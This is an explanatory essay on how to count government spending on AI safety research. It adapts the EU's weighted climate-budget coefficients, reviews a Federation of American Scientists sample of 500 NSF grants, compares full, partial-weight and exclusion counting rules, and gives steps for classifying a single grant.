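The European Union has long counted some spending only partly toward a goal. In 2011, the European Commission proposed devoting at least 20% of the EU's 2014–2020 budget to climate action. Since many programmes serve several aims, officials counted 100% of a programme's spending if they expected it to contribute significantly to climate goals, 40% if moderately, and 0% if little or not at all. A €10 million programme with a moderate contribution added €4 million to the climate total. The Commission adapted this system from markers that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had introduced in 1998 for development aid.

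The Commission reported in 2021 that it had met the target, with €216 billion of climate spending, or 20.1% of the budget. But the European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) estimated that this total was at least €72 billion too high and that the true share was around 13%. More than 80% of the overstatement came from farm spending.

Farm payments show how a small coefficient can produce a large number. Many farmers received payments on condition that they followed rules on matters such as soil protection and animal welfare. The Commission treated 20% of this money as making a moderate contribution to climate action, so it counted:

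20% × 40% = 8%

That 8% added €17.5 billion to the total. The Commission justified the 20% as a stand-in for the penalty farmers faced for breaking the rules. The auditors found that actual penalties were far lower, that many farmers received only a warning, and that small farms were exempt. They also argued that an 8% contribution is insignificant, so the coefficient should have been zero.

Other overstatements came from choosing too high a coefficient. The Commission counted €16.1 billion in payments to farmers in mountains and other difficult areas at 100%. The auditors noted that these payments don't address climate directly and can encourage farmers to maintain production and the emissions it causes. The Commission also counted €15.7 billion for a group of environmental farming schemes. The auditors considered €9.4 billion of that excessive, which is the reduction from lowering the coefficient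 from 100% to 40%.

A stated purpose could be enough to justify a high figure. The European Court of Auditors accepted that €28 billion for "greening", a set of farming practices meant to help the environment, complied with the Commission's method because the rules mentioned climate objectives. But studies had found that greening changed practices on only 2% to 5% of farmland, mostly because farmers already did what it required. The auditors had warned about overestimation in an earlier review that covered both research and agricultural spending.

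An analyst could apply the same three coefficients to AI grants according to how central safety is to each project. This would avoid having to choose a benchmark, but applicants could easily raise the total. For example, adding a paragraph about robustness to a proposal for faster image recognition might get $400,000 of a $1 million grant counted as safety spending, when otherwise none of it would be. The 40% would also be a convention, since nobody has measured how much safety a "moderate" project produces.

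### The 500 grants

In *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, made a rare attempt to estimate what a government agency spends on trustworthy AI. It examined grants for fiscal years 2018 to 2022 from NSF's computer science directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research. In effect, it counted each grant in full according to its stated purpose.

The researchers searched NSF's public database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". They kept the search broad to avoid missing AI grants, and found about 1,000 results a year, many of which weren't about AI. They randomly sampled 100 results from each year, 500 in total. They read the title and abstract of each grant in the sample and assigned it a main research direction, adding a second or third if the project seemed to have several aims.

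Trustworthy AI comprised four categories: robustness and safety, interpretability, fairness, and privacy. A "capabilities" category covered projects that mainly aimed to make AI better at some task, along with general resources such as university computing clusters. Another covered projects that applied existing AI to other subjects, such as climate science. The researchers put grants unrelated to AI in "other" and left them out of the percentages.

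They estimated that 10% to 15% of AI funds each year went to grants whose main aim was trustworthy AI, with no clear trend. Including grants with trustworthy AI as a second or third aim raised the figure for the whole period to about 18%.

| Research line | Share of AI funds | Change from 2018 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% | No clear trend |
| Interpretability | About 2% | No substantial growth |
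| Fairness | About 2% | No clear trend |
| Privacy | No average given | From 0.1% to about 5%, or from under 1% to over 6% |

The study's summary gives the first version of the privacy figures, and its detailed findings give the second. In both versions, privacy grew from the smallest of the four lines to one of the largest. Most of the growth came around fiscal year 2020, and the researchers could not identify the cause.

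The sample is small for estimates this fine. If all 100 grants in a year's sample had been AI grants of equal size, the 95% margin of error for a true share of 13% would be:

1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 100) = 0.066, or 6.6 percentage points

Chance alone could therefore move one year's estimate between about 6% and 20%, so a difference between 10% in one year and 15% in another is weak evidence of a real change. Pooling all 500 grants would reduce the margin to about three points. The real margins are wider, because some of the sampled grants weren't about AI and because a few large grants can make up most of a total. The 0.1% for privacy in 2018 probably represents a single small grant.

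The Federation of American Scientists also describes many of its classifications as judgement calls and asks readers to treat the results with caution. A project to build a system that scores higher on a benchmark and is easier to interpret would count as capabilities research with interpretability as a second aim. Another reader might treat interpretability as the main aim, which would move the whole grant into the main total.

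Counting by programme name would have been simpler but would have missed most of this work. According to the study, NSF's dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI were spending around $20 million a year, about 2.5% of the nearly $800 million for AI research. The sampled grants suggest a figure about five times as high, because researchers also use money from general programmes to work on robustness and privacy.

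### What each rule does to $100

To compare the rules, take $100 of NSF's AI funding and divide it using the study's averages: $6 for robustness, $2 for interpretability and $2 for fairness. Privacy has no published average, so this example assumes $3, roughly midway between its low and high points. A full count gives:

6 + 2 + 2 + 3 = $13

For partial weight, an analyst might reduce each research line in proportion to its capabilities correlation:

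weight = 1 − max(0, correlation)

The "max" sets negative correlations to zero, so no grant counts for more than its cost. Interpretability and privacy have no suitable correlation and keep their full weight. These weights are illustrative, and no funder is known to use them. To apply exclusion instead, the analyst might leave out any line with a correlation above 67.5%, the average correlation between pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks in the 2024 study.

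Robustness and fairness each need a benchmark, and the table uses two different pairs. The first pair is ANLI (81.5%) for robustness and Winogender (75.6%) for fairness. The second is GCG (−28.4%) for robustness and the ambiguous half of BBQ (−37.3%) for fairness. The percentages are the correlations with general capabilities that Ren and colleagues reported.

| Research line | Full count | Partial weight, first pair | Exclusion, first pair | Either rule, second pair |
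|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | $6 | 6 × (1 − 0.815) = $1.11 | $0 | $6 |
| Fairness | $2 | 2 × (1 − 0.756) = $0.49 | $0 | $2 |
| Interpretability | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Privacy (assumed) | $3 | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| **Total** | **$13** | **$6.60** | **$5** | **$13** |

With the first pair, partial weight cuts the total by almost half and exclusion cuts it by more than 60%. With the second, neither rule changes the total. If the first pair's shares held for all of the nearly $800 million a year that NSF spends on AI, the total would be about $104 million at full weight, $53 million at partial weight and $40 million with exclusion.

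Uncertainty in the correlation matters less than the choice of benchmarks. ANLI's 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.91 would put the robustness entry between $2.28 and $0.54 and the total between $7.77 and $6.03. That is a range of $1.74, compared with a difference of $6.40 between the two pairs of benchmarks. Running more models would estimate the correlation more precisely but would not resolve the larger difference between the pairs.

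Neither pair matches the grants well, either. The federation's robustness category includes projects on unfamiliar data and on deliberate attacks, across many kinds of AI system. ANLI covers only logic questions, and few researchers applying for money in 2018 can have had GCG's attacks on chat models in mind. If ImageNet-A represented robustness instead, the $6 would fall to 13 cents.

Exclusion is especially sensitive to small differences in correlation near its cutoff. If AdvGLUE represented robustness, exclusion would keep the full $6 because AdvGLUE's correlation (65.5%) is two points below the cutoff, while partial weight would keep only $2.07. With 26 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.36 to 0.83, so the true value could be on either side of the cutoff.

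The choice of rule can also change the trend. Suppose robustness, fairness and interpretability had stayed at their averages while privacy rose from $0.10 to $5. The full count would have risen by about half, from $10.10 to $15. Under partial weight with the first pair, the total would have risen from $3.70 to $8.60, and a reader would conclude that safety spending had more than doubled. The actual shares of the other lines varied from year to year, but any weighting that shrinks some lines will exaggerate changes in the rest.

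A full count with spillover reported separately would keep the $13 and list what is known about it:

| Entry | Per $100 of AI funding |
|---|---|
| Main aim is trustworthy AI | $13 |
| Of this, lines where benchmarks give conflicting correlations (robustness, fairness) | $8 |
| Of this, lines without a suitable correlation (interpretability, privacy) | $5 |
| Trustworthy AI is a second or third aim (not in the total) | About $5 |
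| Capability spillover of the funded methods | Not measured |

Readers can use the $13 total, or calculate a lower one from this table if they think correlated research should count for less. The most important gap is in the last row. The federation classified grants by their abstracts and didn't examine their results, so nobody knows how many of these projects raised general capabilities.

### How each rule fails

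A full count by stated purpose depends on what applicants write. NSF's abstracts are short public summaries and may omit aims described in the full proposal. A project whose stated aim is "reliable perception" might be a serious study of rare failures or an attempt to beat an accuracy record. The count can also miss safety work if a safety researcher emphasises performance to get money from a general machine-learning programme.

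Standard phrases in grant abstracts can distort a careless count. Many abstracts in the federation's sample described efforts to include researchers from under-represented groups, and a keyword search would have counted these passages as fairness research. The federation ignored them because it was interested in how models behave. It also recommends that NSF consider asking every AI applicant how the project contributes to trustworthy AI, and suggests that reviewers could favour projects with potential benefits. This would give analysts more to read, but it would give every applicant a reason to claim a contribution.

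Excluding research that correlates with general capabilities encourages applicants and analysts to choose whichever benchmark gives the total they want. Letting reviewers judge what to exclude, as in the NSF call, avoids this problem, but two reviewers can disagree about whether better accuracy is the "primary" route to safety. A skilled applicant can also describe the same experiment in a way that satisfies either reviewer.

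Partial weight has the same weakness, and it also rewards research lines that nobody has tested. In the $6.60 total, $5 comes from interpretability and privacy, which keep their full weight only because no suitable correlation exists. Giving them no weight would reduce the total to $1.60, with no better justification. A $1 million project that studies both robustness and interpretability would count for $185,000 if filed under robustness with ANLI as the benchmark, but for the full $1 million if filed under interpretability. Researchers would also have less reason to develop a benchmark for an untested line, since a high correlation could only lower their share.

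Separate reporting avoids these distortions in the total, but it takes more work from the analyst and more care from the reader. Most grants will have no controlled comparison of models with and without the funded method, especially soon after the award. A team that does report one may have chosen a capability measure that makes the spillover look small. People who quote the total may also leave out the notes, and the total is then no better than a plain full count. The analyst can reduce this risk by putting the main qualification in the same sentence as the total, as in "$13 per $100, of which $8 is in lines where some benchmarks closely track general capability."

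Separate reporting is the best of the four rules for recording what a funder has spent, because it keeps real costs in the total without hiding the evidence on capability. Exclusion by judgement is more useful in a funding call, where a programme officer must reject some proposals and can ask applicants for more information. Partial weight is hardest to defend when the weight comes from a correlation. It makes more sense when a mixed grant is divided according to its budget, because the analyst can point to the staff and equipment that each part paid for.

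### Steps for one grant

1. **Write down the rule first.** State which properties count as safety, what happens to mixed projects and which documents you will use. Do this before looking at any correlations or totals.

2. **Read more than the abstract where possible.** Look for the full proposal, progress reports and publications. If only the abstract is available, record that.

3. **Name the failure that the project should prevent.** "A robot falls on wet ground" is specific enough to check. "AI becomes more trustworthy" isn't. If the documents don't identify a failure, mark the grant as unclear and ask the funder or the researchers.

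4. **Ask how the project would prevent it.** If the only route is better ordinary performance, classify the grant as capability research. If the project works on the failure directly, classify it as safety research, even if ordinary performance may improve too.

5. **Divide mixed grants by cost.** Use the budget for each part of the work. Without a breakdown, assign the whole grant to its main aim and list the second aim separately.

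6. **Enter the money once.** Use the amount the funder has paid, or label it clearly as a commitment. The EU's auditors found that some planned climate spending might never take place, and that in one case the Commission had included money from national governments. Joint programmes carry a similar risk. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures contributed to the NSF safety programme, so adding its full cost to both NSF's total and theirs would count some dollars twice.

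7. **Record the correlation separately.** Choose the benchmark that best matches the failure in step 3 and give its correlation with the interval. If none fits, write "unmeasured".

8. **Add spillover when results appear.** Report both numbers from any with-and-without test, but leave the amount in the total unchanged.

9. **Have a second person repeat steps 3 to 5.** They should work without seeing the first person's answers. For a large portfolio, a random sample is enough. Publish how often the two agreed, along with the classification of each grant, as the federation did for its sample.

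Researchers on the University of Pennsylvania's robot project, for example, intend to prevent failures such as slips and falls in unfamiliar terrain by collecting informative data and teaching the robot to recognise new conditions, so the project counts as safety research. It belongs to the smaller of the programme's two award classes, which caps its budget at $800,000. The University of California, Berkeley is a partner, and NSF lets universities submit a joint project as separate linked proposals, so the analyst should check whether the database lists the money as one award or two.

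The 2024 study includes no correlation for walking robots, so that entry is "unmeasured". To check for spillover, the analyst would look for a test of the robot on ordinary flat ground with and without the new training. If the robot walks faster or completes more tasks there with the training, the analyst should report that next to the cost of the grant.
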